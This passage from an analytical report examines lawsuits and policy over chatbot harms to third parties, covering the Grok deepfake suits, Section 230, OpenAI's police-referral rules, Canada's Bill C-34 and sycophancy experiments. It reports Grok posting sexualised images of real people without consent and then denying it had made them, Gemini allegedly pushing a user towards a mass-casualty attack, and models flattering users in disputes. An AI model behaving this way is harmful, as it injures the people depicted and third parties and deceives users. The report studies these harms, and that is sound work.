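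- On 20 October a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit against her, which she had called "jurisdictional bullying" (Clough's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026)).

Because of these rulings, she has to defend herself against xAI while she pursues her own claim. None of them decides whether xAI wronged her.

### The class actions

On 23 January a woman from South Carolina sued xAI in federal court in San José, California, on behalf of herself and everyone in the United States whom Grok had shown in sexualised or revealing pictures without their consent. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version that showed her in a revealing bikini.

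According to her complaint, X at first refused to remove the picture. She also complained to Grok, whose replies called the picture "invasive" but denied that Grok had made it or could make images. X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She lost about five hours' pay and worried that her employer would think the picture was real.

Three more people have joined the case, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One is a man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another is known as South Carolina Roe, and the article does not say that she uses X. She alleges that her father, whom police had arrested on child sexual abuse material charges, used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those pictures did not appear on X.

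The complaint makes eleven claims, according to Hendrix (2026). They include strict product liability, negligence and public nuisance, and the complaint also accuses xAI of defamation and of exploiting people's likenesses for profit. One reason for using such general claims may be that the federal statute on disclosing intimate images covers nudity and sexual acts, which an ordinary bikini picture doesn't show.

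The design claim looks the strongest. The complaint says that other companies filter sexual material out of their training data, hire outsiders to test their safeguards, block suspect requests, and check finished pictures before showing them. It argues that xAI did none of this adequately. xAI's changes in January support the argument that a safer design was possible. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but let them use it to prove that the repair was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

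The complaint also quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, which by default place "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". It concludes that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make sexual deepfakes of adults. That conclusion is stronger than the quotation supports, because the quoted words permit adult material but do not instruct Grok to undress real people. The instructions are also for one version of Grok's language model and may not have governed image editing on X. They are better evidence of an omission, because they included a rule against child sexual abuse material but apparently none against sexualising real adults.

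The alternative claim of a manufacturing defect is weak. Such a defect normally means that one item came out differently from the rest, like a cracked bottle, but Grok did much the same thing for everyone who asked.

The defamation claim depends on viewers taking the picture for a real photograph. Someone who sees it as a reply from Grok's account is unlikely to do so, but the complaint says the picture itself had no label, so a saved copy could easily mislead an employer.

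xAI tried to move this case to Texas too. It said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that the New Jersey plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that companies usually choose courts near their offices. X chose a Texas district where it is not based, which he called a form of "judge shopping".

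Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on 28 September to transfer the case or to pause it during related criminal proceedings (Konnath, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, 2026). He had already let the plaintiffs stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). A transfer was probably harder to justify because Roe never joined X and so cannot have accepted its terms.

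The suit is still a proposed class action. Judge Pitts will have to decide whether the members' claims are similar enough to try together, and consent could be an obstacle because it may differ from picture to picture. Without a class, few people would sue over a loss as small as five hours' pay.

In March, three people from Tennessee filed a separate proposed class action in the same federal district. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the firms representing them, alleges that people used Grok to turn real photographs of the plaintiffs into child sexual abuse material, partly through other companies' apps that had licensed xAI's technology. Where such an app was involved, xAI will presumably argue that the app's operator was responsible. The plaintiffs answer that xAI knowingly sold the capability without the usual protections.

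Two more plaintiffs have since joined, and the suit now also names Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs' law firm accuses xAI of having "obstructed" a police investigation, while NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* describes the allegation more mildly, as a failure to share enough information about a suspect. The plaintiffs have a legal advantage over the Tumbler Ridge families, because federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know of, whereas no statute clearly required OpenAI to report a threat of violence.

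### Section 230 and pictures made by the company's own model

In her complaint against OpenAI, Vandana Joshi tried to rule out in advance a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That defence is more obvious for a company whose chatbot posts on a social network, because social networks rely on it when they are sued over posts.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the provider of an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore lose the protection for material it helped to make, even if a user helped too.

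The law gives strong protection to a company that only hosts pictures. A man sued X after someone copied his commercial pornography and uploaded it there without his permission. In February 2026, Chief Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas held that Section 230 barred his claims against X, according to Reason's *X and XXX (but No XX)* (2026). O'Connor is also the judge in xAI's suit against St. Clair.

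Her complaint, as quoted by The Verge, argues that her case is different because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation". On this view, xAI is the only content provider, since the user typed a few words and xAI's model generated the picture and posted it from xAI's account.

xAI has so far fought mainly over where the cases belong, and it does not appear to have obtained a ruling on Section 230 in any of them. Musk has given the outline of an answer in public, writing in January that Grok generates images only when users request them. A lawyer could develop this into the argument that the user chose the photograph and asked for the change, and that Grok is a tool like any photo editor.

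Both sides can cite the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website had no protection for questions it made users answer about their sex, sexual orientation and children, because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly unlawful about the listings. But it was still protected for a blank box in which users wrote whatever they liked. The court also said that offering a neutral tool does not make a company the developer of what people do with it.

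Grok looks much less like the blank box. Someone who uses a photo editor to undress a woman has to supply or paint the body. When a user types "remove her clothes", Grok generates everything the photograph did not show, and the plaintiffs object to that generated part. xAI's argument is weaker still where the software went beyond the request. The class complaint says that in August 2025 a reporter using Grok's "spicy" mode asked for pictures of Taylor Swift, without asking for nudity, and received topless videos.

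The closest recent ruling came in March 2026, when a California federal judge ruled in a suit by people who had lost money in a share fraud advertised on Meta's platforms. The judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements, according to Atkins's *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (2026). The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think the ruling could make it easier to sue platforms that supply such tools, but they stress that it came at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

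If other judges follow that approach, xAI would struggle to end the Grok suits early on this ground. Its contribution is also easier to show than Meta's, because Grok turned innocent photographs into sexualised ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that text written by AI would fall outside Section 230, but remarks at a hearing are not binding, and the Court has not decided the point.

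Section 230 may protect X better than it protects xAI. X could argue that it only hosted pictures from another content provider, though it would have to persuade a court that an affiliated company counts as "another". Even if Section 230 does not apply, xAI can raise the free-speech and product-status defences that OpenAI has used in Florida.

### Harm from doing what the user asked

Soelberg's estate says that ChatGPT made him more ill, and Chail was psychotic by the time he reached Windsor. The Grok users wanted sexualised pictures of other people and got them. Nothing suggests that these users were typically deluded, although the suits contain very little about them and most are unnamed.

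Grok served its users in the sense that it followed their instructions, and this did not obviously harm them. Some risked prosecution, and Roe's father faces charges, but most seem to have suffered nothing. The harm fell instead on the people in the pictures, who had to get the images removed, explain them to others and worry about where copies might turn up. This makes the Grok cases the clearest examples of a multi-principal failure.

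The people depicted needed Grok to refuse requests that, from the user's side, had nothing wrong with them. Greater honesty from the chatbot might have saved Soelberg's mother, but it would not have helped here, because the users who tagged @grok had no false belief to correct. Better care for the users' mental health would not have made much difference either.

xAI's stated rule would not always produce that refusal. In the same post in which he denied knowing of naked underage images, Musk wrote that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the law of each country. A bikini picture of an unwilling woman can be lawful in many places and still humiliate her.

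Causation is also easier to prove because the request is plainly connected to the injury. In the shooting cases, OpenAI can blame the gunman's later choice. When Grok replies publicly, xAI's software acts after the user does, and the picture it posts is the injury. The picture can reach an audience without anyone doing anything more, although someone may still have to share pictures made privately in the app. xAI can argue that users would have found another "nudify" tool, and the class complaint itself says that sexual deepfakes were common on X by 2023. But another tool would not have posted the result under the victim's own photograph, for free and within moments.

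The warning signs were also easier to find than in Phoenix Ikner's thirteen months of messages, because a single request contained both the photograph and the instruction to undress the person in it. Some people do ask for revealing pictures of themselves, and the request did not show whether the person pictured had consented. That uncertainty does little to help xAI against St. Clair if she can prove that she had already told Grok, in public, that she did not consent.

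## What the plaintiffs want chatbot makers to do, and what it would cost

Several of these plaintiffs want changes to the chatbots as well as money. Suzanne Adams's estate is asking for an order requiring safeguards in ChatGPT. Tiru Chabba's family wants more safeguards, according to Gold, and their lawyer said OpenAI should deal with a product's dangers before the public can use it. Jane Doe's requests were more specific because she needed an emergency order about one man. In their complaints, plaintiffs mention other measures only as things OpenAI failed to do. A court could find such a failure negligent without ordering the company to change anything.

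| Measure | Who asks for it, or objects to its absence | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging delusions | The Adams and Soelberg estates | Helps him, though he may not like it |
| Ending dangerous conversations | Soelberg's estate | Restrains him, and could help or harm him |
| Lasting bans | Doe, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs | Restrains him |
| Warning a potential victim | Doe | Acts against his wishes |
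| Police referral | Doe, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs | Acts against his wishes, but may be good for him |

Of the changes the plaintiffs want, challenging delusions burdens users least, but a chatbot can do it too much. Some people who say they are being followed are right. If Doe had described her former boyfriend's behaviour to a chatbot that challenged every story of persecution, it would have wrongly challenged hers.

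Families of users also want chatbots to cut off certain conversations. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide, wants a court to order independent safety audits and "hard stops" on self-harm conversations, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*.

A lasting ban works only when the company recognises a banned user who comes back. OpenAI already had a system for this when Jesse Van Rootselaar opened her second account, but it did not detect her. Identity checks would work better, but every user would have to go through them to keep out the few who are banned.

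To warn a potential victim, the company has to work out who is in danger, usually from one person's side of the story. Cheryl Gates allegedly told ChatGPT that her husband might poison her. A company that believed her would have warned the wrong spouse. Police can at least make inquiries before they alarm anyone.

OpenAI has also tried alerting people closer to the user. In July 2026 it extended its notices to parents to cover violations involving violence, according to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı*. In April it had announced a "trusted contact" feature for adults, who must choose in advance someone for OpenAI to contact if they may need support. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who allegedly came to trust nobody but the chatbot, might well not have chosen anyone.

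### OpenAI's rule for calling the police

When OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, its test for a police referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). OpenAI made only about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

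Staff disagreed about whether that was enough. At a meeting that summer, they went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted far more referrals, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. In one case, OpenAI had contacted the police about a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It didn't report a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun. The employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

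The wording of the test has hardly changed. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, the company said it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It described a process with four steps:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
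3. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.
4. OpenAI contacts the police if it finds the risk imminent and credible.

The larger change is in how staff apply the test. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, sixteen days after the shooting. Staff can now judge a risk to be imminent even if the user never discusses the "target, means, and timing" of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025.

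That admission doesn't prove the original decision was negligent, since a company can improve a rule that was reasonable. The timing may be more awkward for OpenAI, because O'Leary wrote that it had brought in the experts "several months ago", so it had probably begun loosening its criteria before the attack on 10 February. If so, it could have reviewed cases it had recently turned down. Nothing public suggests that it did, and the plaintiffs will presumably ask why.

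In the same letter, OpenAI promised Canada that it would:

- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to local services;
- get better at detecting banned users who return;
- periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems;
- work with the government on the referral criteria.

The letter has no deadlines for these promises, and it does not provide for anyone outside OpenAI to check on them.

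Referrals have since risen sharply. OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. Judging roughly by the Journal's figures, OpenAI now refers users at about 27 to 53 times the old rate. But the old figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case.

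The total also doesn't show how many referrals were justified, though at least one seems to have been. OpenAI's systems flagged a 25-year-old man who had told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An employee read the messages and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian account of a report in the German newspaper Bild. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be more useful if it included the outcomes of referrals.

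In the October post, OpenAI also announced limits on what ChatGPT will tell users about past mass attacks, even if the same details are on other websites. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. These changes are in tension with OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University cases, where it has stressed that ChatGPT's answers were publicly available. The company now evidently thinks there can be good reason to withhold public information from some users.

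### What other developers have published

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, deals with third parties mainly through its instructions to the model. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude is supposed to act for its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) while still caring about everyone else. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests.

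Under the constitution, Claude must also, for now, rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement about this. OpenAI's process likewise requires a person to step in before a case goes from the chatbot to the police. But a constitution for a model does not settle when a company's staff should contact the police, which is the main issue in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

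Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over ending conversations. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive chats in August 2025, but told them not to use it when a user might be about to harm himself or someone else. OpenAI's October plan would let ChatGPT end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence. Anthropic's rule makes sense if the chatbot can still calm the user down or send him to someone who can, and OpenAI's does if the conversation is feeding the fixation, as the plaintiffs say happened. The better policy probably depends on how well the chatbot behaves in long conversations, and ChatGPT behaved badly in Soelberg's published chats.

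### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Some plaintiffs, including Chabba's family, say that OpenAI should have noticed danger that no employee had seen. To do this across all its users, a company would have to find a very small number of dangerous people among an enormous number of harmless ones.

A worked example shows the difficulty. Its assumptions are illustrative, not measurements:

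- 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week.
- One in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack.
- An automated detector catches 99% of the planners.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector catches about 119 of the 120 planners, but it also flags 0.1% of nearly 1.2 billion innocent people, or about 1.2 million, so only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. Even if planners were ten times as common, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

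Human review helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true cases. The company could also raise the threshold so that the detector flags only the most alarming chats. Suppose that at that setting it catches half of the planners and flags one innocent person in 100,000.

| Each week | Detector alone | Detector, then human review | Stricter detector, then human review |
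|---|---|---|---|
| People reported to police | About 1,200,000 | About 12,100 | About 174 |
| Planners among them | 119 | 107 | 54 |
| Planners missed | 1 | 13 | 66 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 0.01% | 0.9% | 31% |

With human review alone, police would receive more than 12,000 reports a week, over 99% of them mistaken. If each case took five minutes to review, the company would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers. With the higher threshold, it would need about 25, and nearly a third of the reports would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the people planning attacks. Unless a company can improve the detector or the reviewing, it can't reduce false reports without missing more of these people.

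Real detectors are probably worse than the one in the example. Wrigley and Hanson report in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that no widely accepted and consistently accurate method exists for detecting self-harm risk outside clinical settings, and that language models often miss the risk when people express it indirectly. Violence towards others is unlikely to be easier to detect. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the software, because convincing fiction could fool both.

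Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would overstate the number of people flagged in a year, because the detector would flag the same people repeatedly. OpenAI's actual rate of about 15 referrals a week is far below the figures in every column, which suggests a very high threshold, far fewer dangerous users than assumed, or both.

False alarms matter less when the response is mild. If a chatbot shows a helpline number to 1.2 million people who don't need it, each loses a few seconds. A detector too inaccurate to justify calling the police could still be good enough for telling the chatbot to be more careful. The measures the plaintiffs want that go against the user's wishes need the most reliable evidence.

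### The privacy objection and the victims' reply

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wants AI companies to be more open about their practices instead of reporting more users to the police. One argument against wide reporting is that people might stop confiding in chatbots. A man with violent thoughts that he would never act on may tell a chatbot about them because he is too ashamed to tell anyone else. If he expects it to report him, he will probably keep quiet, and the chatbot won't be able to steer him towards help.

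Some evidence from therapy suggests that a duty meant to protect victims can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn of dangerous patients, and estimated that the requirement raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided the patients most likely to be violent. This is only one study, and its findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots.

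A system designed to flag users like Chail and Ikner, who both discussed suicide with their chatbots, would also flag many suicidal users who are a danger mainly to themselves. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning (ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

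A police visit can also do harm. According to Mint, OpenAI argued internally that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person and the family. In the United States, police sometimes shoot people in a mental health crisis. The Texas teenager's case shows how hard it can be to decide whether to call the police. He isn't known to have hurt anyone, so a referral might look like a false alarm in hindsight, but officers might have found a troubled boy with access to a gun.

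The Tumbler Ridge victims have a strong reply, because OpenAI had already read the chats. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed Van Rootselaar's posts. The company could have called the police about her without monitoring anyone else. The false-alarm calculation doesn't excuse it either, because human review eliminates most of those false alarms, and her case had already passed that stage.

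Privacy still matters after an employee has read a chat, because police can search a home, make an arrest and keep a record for years, whereas OpenAI can only close an account. But the added intrusion seems modest when trained reviewers think a user may be about to kill someone. The reply also applies to Doe's case, since she told OpenAI about her stalker herself. It does not help Chabba's family, because no employee is known to have read Ikner's chats before the shooting. To catch him, OpenAI would have needed the kind of wide search that produces so many false alarms.

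Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, thinks that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that nobody can tell whether a company's private threshold for reporting is working. Publishing the number of referrals would help, but outsiders would also need to know how often police found a real danger and how many of the people OpenAI decided not to report went on to hurt someone.

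### Reporting laws

No law passed in Canada or the United States in 2026 appears to require a chatbot company to tell the police about a threat of violence. The Canadian government came closest with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced in June.

Canada's Bill C-34 would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to hurt himself or others, and to direct him to a service where he could reach a person immediately. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would not have to search proactively for all harmful content, but they would have to publish their safety policies and internal statistics. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill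 C-34)* contrasts this publication requirement with a duty to report.

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, called the bill a promising step but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" she had asked for (Government of British Columbia (2026)). Her concern is understandable, because guidelines might leave companies with much the same discretion OpenAI used in June 2025.

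Civil-liberties critics fear that companies will report too much. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies facing unclear duties and such large fines will do more than the law requires. Vague rules could have this effect on cautious companies and still lead careless ones to report too little, so the two complaints are compatible.

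American states have concentrated on protecting users. Twelve have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists their common themes as disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protection of minors, crisis protocols, and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. The list does not include telling the police about threats to other people. California's newest law, signed on 10 September, requires a protocol for children at risk of suicide or self-harm (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). States could still go further, as legislators introduced nearly a hundred chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

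Existing laws show what a duty to report might look like. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unclear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot. In the United States, companies must report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, which is hundreds of times its rate of police referrals for violence. But an illegal image is usually easier to recognise than an intention to kill, so a similar duty for threats would produce many more mistaken reports.

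Bill C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December, when the minister responsible, Marc Miller, said he was open to reasonable amendments (Head Topics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026)). It must still pass the House and the Senate, and Global News reports that the new regulator would take about 18 months to set up. British Columbia had also been pressing Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to deal with AI, and CityNews reports that Sharma has asked the province's new Conservative government to keep doing so.

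## How much a lawsuit can prove about a chatbot

Lawmakers choosing between these rules need to know how often chatbots contribute to harm against people who don't use them, and whether the chatbot usually misleads its user or simply does what the user asks. Lawsuits can't answer either question well. If Suzanne Adams's estate wins at trial, a jury will have decided that ChatGPT probably contributed to one death, perhaps after seeing the full chat history and OpenAI's internal records, which outside researchers rarely get. The verdict would be strong evidence about Stein-Erik Soelberg but weak evidence about other users, because the cases that reach court aren't representative.

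### How an injury becomes a lawsuit

A victim has to know that a chatbot played a part before she can sue over it. A dead user's family may find the conversations on his phone, but a third party usually has no such access. Jane Doe learned about the reports because her stalker sent them out, and James Gates says he understood his wife's behaviour only after reading her logs. Somebody defrauded by a business partner may never find out that the partner used a chatbot to plan the fraud. Lawsuits therefore probably miss a larger share of the harm to third parties than of the harm to users.

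The victim then needs a lawyer. Edelson PC, which represents Adams's estate, Doe and the first seven Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, works on contingency, so its clients pay only if they win. A firm paid this way needs cases with large damages and a defendant able to pay them. It therefore has more reason to take cases about deaths and catastrophic injuries than about humiliation or lost work, and to sue OpenAI than a small developer. The firm also invites potential clients to contact it, and describes its approach as "identifying the next category of AI harm". A firm looking for new categories has less reason to take a tenth stalking case than a first, so its filings may show the variety of harms better than their frequency.

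The plaintiff's lawyer also chooses which chats to quote and how to describe them, and has a reason to present compliance as manipulation. A product-liability claim needs a defect, and it is much easier to call a chatbot defective if it deceived a vulnerable man than if it answered his question correctly. A claim that the chatbot simply answered questions also has to overcome the defences OpenAI raised in Florida, that the information was public and that the answers are protected speech.

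Vandana Joshi's complaint may be an example, since the published chats support its account of factual answers much better than its claim that ChatGPT encouraged Phoenix Ikner's delusions. The emphasis on encouragement can spread beyond the courts. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) describes the suits as being about whether chatbots "actively encourage" users to commit crimes and harm people. Some suits do focus on assistance. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, and the Grok suits are mostly about the chatbot complying with users' requests. But someone who read only the complaints would probably overestimate how often chatbots mislead users and underestimate how often they just help them.

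Trials could correct some of this, but many suits settle first. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google disclosed settlements on confidential terms in five cases across four states, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Companies have the most to gain from settling the cases with the most damaging evidence, so the cases that reach a verdict may not be representative.

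### Counting complaints and counting incidents

Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits in early September 2026 over harm to users or the people around them. Thirty new suits and seven from April concerned the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so a single shooting accounted for well over half of the total.

The table covers the private suits against OpenAI that are identifiable from court papers and press reports up to that point. Lawyers filed seven of them in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager who had used ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

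| Incident | Suits over harm to the user | Suits over harm to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 0 | 37 |
| Florida State University shooting | 0 | 4 |
| Deaths of Adams and Soelberg | 1 | 1 |
| Stalking of Jane Doe | 0 | 1 |
| Death of Adam Raine | 1 | 0 |
| Seven users in the November 2025 suits (seven incidents) | 7 | 0 |
| **Total: 12 incidents** | **9** | **43** |

Third parties brought 43 of these 52 suits (83%), but they were hurt in only four of the twelve incidents, and one of those four also led to a suit on the user's behalf. By February 2026, four more suits had joined the coordinated California cases or applied to join them. These four suits probably concern users, and including them would lower the third-party share to 77% of suits and a quarter of incidents. The list is surely incomplete, and most of the missing suits are probably about users too, since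 the press rarely misses a suit over a shooting.

The number of incidents is a better guide to how chatbots go wrong than the number of complaints, which shows how much litigation OpenAI faces. All 37 Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, concern the same user's conversations. If the thirty September plaintiffs had filed together, the total would be 29 suits lower, even though ChatGPT would have done the same things. Counting complaints can also understate the number of injuries, because the class action over Grok is a single complaint that could cover a very large number of them.

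This is a problem for incident databases too. The OECD's monitor recorded the seven November suits, which concern injuries to seven people, as one incident in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025). Five days later it apparently recorded them again as a second incident, in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025).

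Totals also go out of date quickly. On 2 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks AI litigation, listed six product-liability suits, five against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. Four days later, the seven new suits more than doubled that number. With the two suits over the Greenwich deaths, the year's total was at least fifteen, but the figure in Frances and Pierre (2026), an interview between two psychiatrists, is "at least 10". On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI over its design and marketing of ChatGPT (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), which added eight complaints but not necessarily any new injuries.

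The suits in the table also come from few lawyers. Excluding the thirty filed in September, Edelson PC brought ten of the remaining 22, and two organisations working together brought the seven from November. According to one of those organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the seven complaints allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release without proper testing. Adams's estate makes a similar allegation. The seven complaints describe separate injuries, but their shared claim about GPT-4o's design comes from one legal team's investigation.

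### A father's suit about an attack on strangers

Sorting suits by plaintiff can hide a danger to third parties. Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists defective design and negligence leading to wrongful death as the two main claims. Both concern the effect of Google's chatbot, Gemini, on Jonathan, so the case would count as harm to a user in a table like the one above.

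According to the complaint's summary, quoted in the Miami Herald, Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he was to lead a war to free it. Gemini then allegedly pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the alleged mission included destroying all witnesses. The complaint says that Jonathan drove to the place but gave up when a truck he was waiting for never came. He killed himself a few days later.

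Nobody else was hurt, so no third party had a claim for injury. If the truck had come and Jonathan had carried out the attack, victims' families might have filed dozens of suits, even though Gemini would have told him the same things up to that point. Because lawsuits depend on injuries, they mostly leave out near misses, which can reveal just as much about how a chatbot behaves.

Descriptions of the complaint differ on how close Jonathan came to carrying out an attack. The headline on O'Brien's report says he "resisted" Gemini's call for one. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) says he "considered" carrying one out, while the Miami Herald refers to a "failed act of violence". Edelson PC, which represents his father, says Gemini led him to "attempt" an attack. A researcher working from these accounts could record an attempted attack or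 no attempt.

The Tumbler Ridge case has the reverse problem, because it counts only as harm to other people. Jesse Van Rootselaar also died, and ChatGPT may have failed her too, but nobody appears to have sued on her behalf.

### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers who control the conversations can avoid many of these biases. The most relevant experiments with real people concern sycophancy in everyday quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405.

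In the most realistic experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either took their side or didn't.

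| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right, with the flattering reply | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbot's attitude very likely caused these differences. It is much harder to show cause and effect this clearly in a lawsuit. But the live experiment compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The drop in willingness to repair the conflict was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers chose fairly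 minor conflicts, in which being slower to apologise is very different from attacking someone.

In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Such advice could hurt a third party even if it contained no false statements.

It made no significant difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. A flattering friend might therefore do as much damage per reply, but the researchers found that chatbots flatter more. Across eleven models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. This second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models in the preprint had to choose one of two verdicts, and random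 guessing would have favored the poster about 50% of the time.

### Tests with delusional users

No ethics committee would let researchers assign psychotic people to a chatbot that agrees with them, so researchers have studied real conversations afterwards or written artificial ones.

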